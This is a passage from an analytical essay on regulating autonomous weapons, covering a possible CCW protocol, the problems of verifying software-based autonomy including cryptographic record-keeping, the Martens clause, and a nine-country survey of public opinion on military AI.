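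The instrument would oblige states to regulate companies at home only if it were binding and included that duty. The CCW's amended protocol on mines requires members to take legal and other measures against violations by people under their jurisdiction. Its protocol on blinding lasers has no equivalent clause, though it does forbid states to transfer the weapons. A new protocol that restricted only use would let a company in a member state keep developing a banned weapon for customers elsewhere. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people covers development as well as use, so it would give governments a reason to stop such work earlier.

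A binding protocol would also change what companies' existing contracts for "all lawful uses" cover. If the United States joined a protocol that banned autonomous weapons aimed at people, those contracts would no longer cover such weapons, and no company would have to refuse that use itself. The US vote in October makes joining unlikely for now.

### Verifying autonomy that depends on software

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has no inspectors. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can visit factories and take samples to look for traces of chemicals, but a software update that lets a drone attack without its pilot's confirmation leaves no such traces.

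The capability test helps a little, since a government could not excuse an autonomous mode by promising to leave it off. But In den Bosch's explanation does not settle whether "capable" refers to the software installed on the drone or to any software its hardware could run. If it means the installed software, a state could pass an inspection and install the autonomous version the next day. If it includes future updates, almost any armed drone with a camera and a good processor would count as autonomous, making the definition too broad to be useful.

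Investigators could look for indirect signs. A drone with no communications link must finish its mission alone, and 10 operators can't individually choose targets for 1,000 drones that attack in the same minute. These signs would reveal only the clearest cases, because a link on board does not prove that anyone used it.

Keeping records is more promising. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies record what the operator saw and did in each attack, then deposit a short cryptographic code computed from the record. The code reveals nothing about the attack, but if anyone later alters the record, it will no longer match the code. A state accused of a violation could then show inspectors the original record without opening all its other files. The method depends on the state recording every attack, including those it would prefer to hide. The records would also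 be more reliable evidence that a person had pressed a button than that the person had thought about the target, and Lavender's users could have produced a complete set of them.

Opponents can fairly object that an unverifiable treaty restrains honest states while others cheat. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has worked well without inspections, but armies had less to gain from those lasers than they have from autonomous drones. The objection is weaker against a ban on unpredictable weapons, because a state gains little by secretly fielding a weapon that may hit its own forces, as Patriot did. But a state could gain a good deal by secretly letting drones select and attack infantry, so the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people is the rule that most needs verification. Investigators would probably have to rely on captured drones, witnesses and leaks.

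### Public conscience and a nine-country survey

Campaigners often argue that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience, a phrase that has legal weight because of the Martens clause. The clause dates from the Hague peace conference of 1899 and reappears in Additional Protocol I. Where no treaty covers a case, it keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon illegal by itself, but a claim about what the public thinks can be tested.

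*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to fit an explanation to the results afterwards. They asked about six military uses of AI that differed in how lethal they were and how much control people kept. They compared three possible influences on support for these uses: general attitudes to AI, opposition in principle to machines that kill on their own, and views on foreign policy.

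People who saw AI as beneficial were substantially more willing to support its military use. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, although the researchers had expected them to be less so. This may be because people who think AI is dangerous also think it is powerful, and don't want their own country to be without it. The survey measured an association, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

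The researchers call public opinion "conditionally permissive", with unease concentrated on fully autonomous lethal force. This is consistent with the claim that people object to machines that kill without human control, but it contradicts the broader claim that the public rejects military AI as a whole. It also fits a two-tier treaty better than a complete ban. It does not show exactly where diplomats should draw the line, because someone uneasy about a drone that hunts soldiers may feel differently about one that hunts radars.
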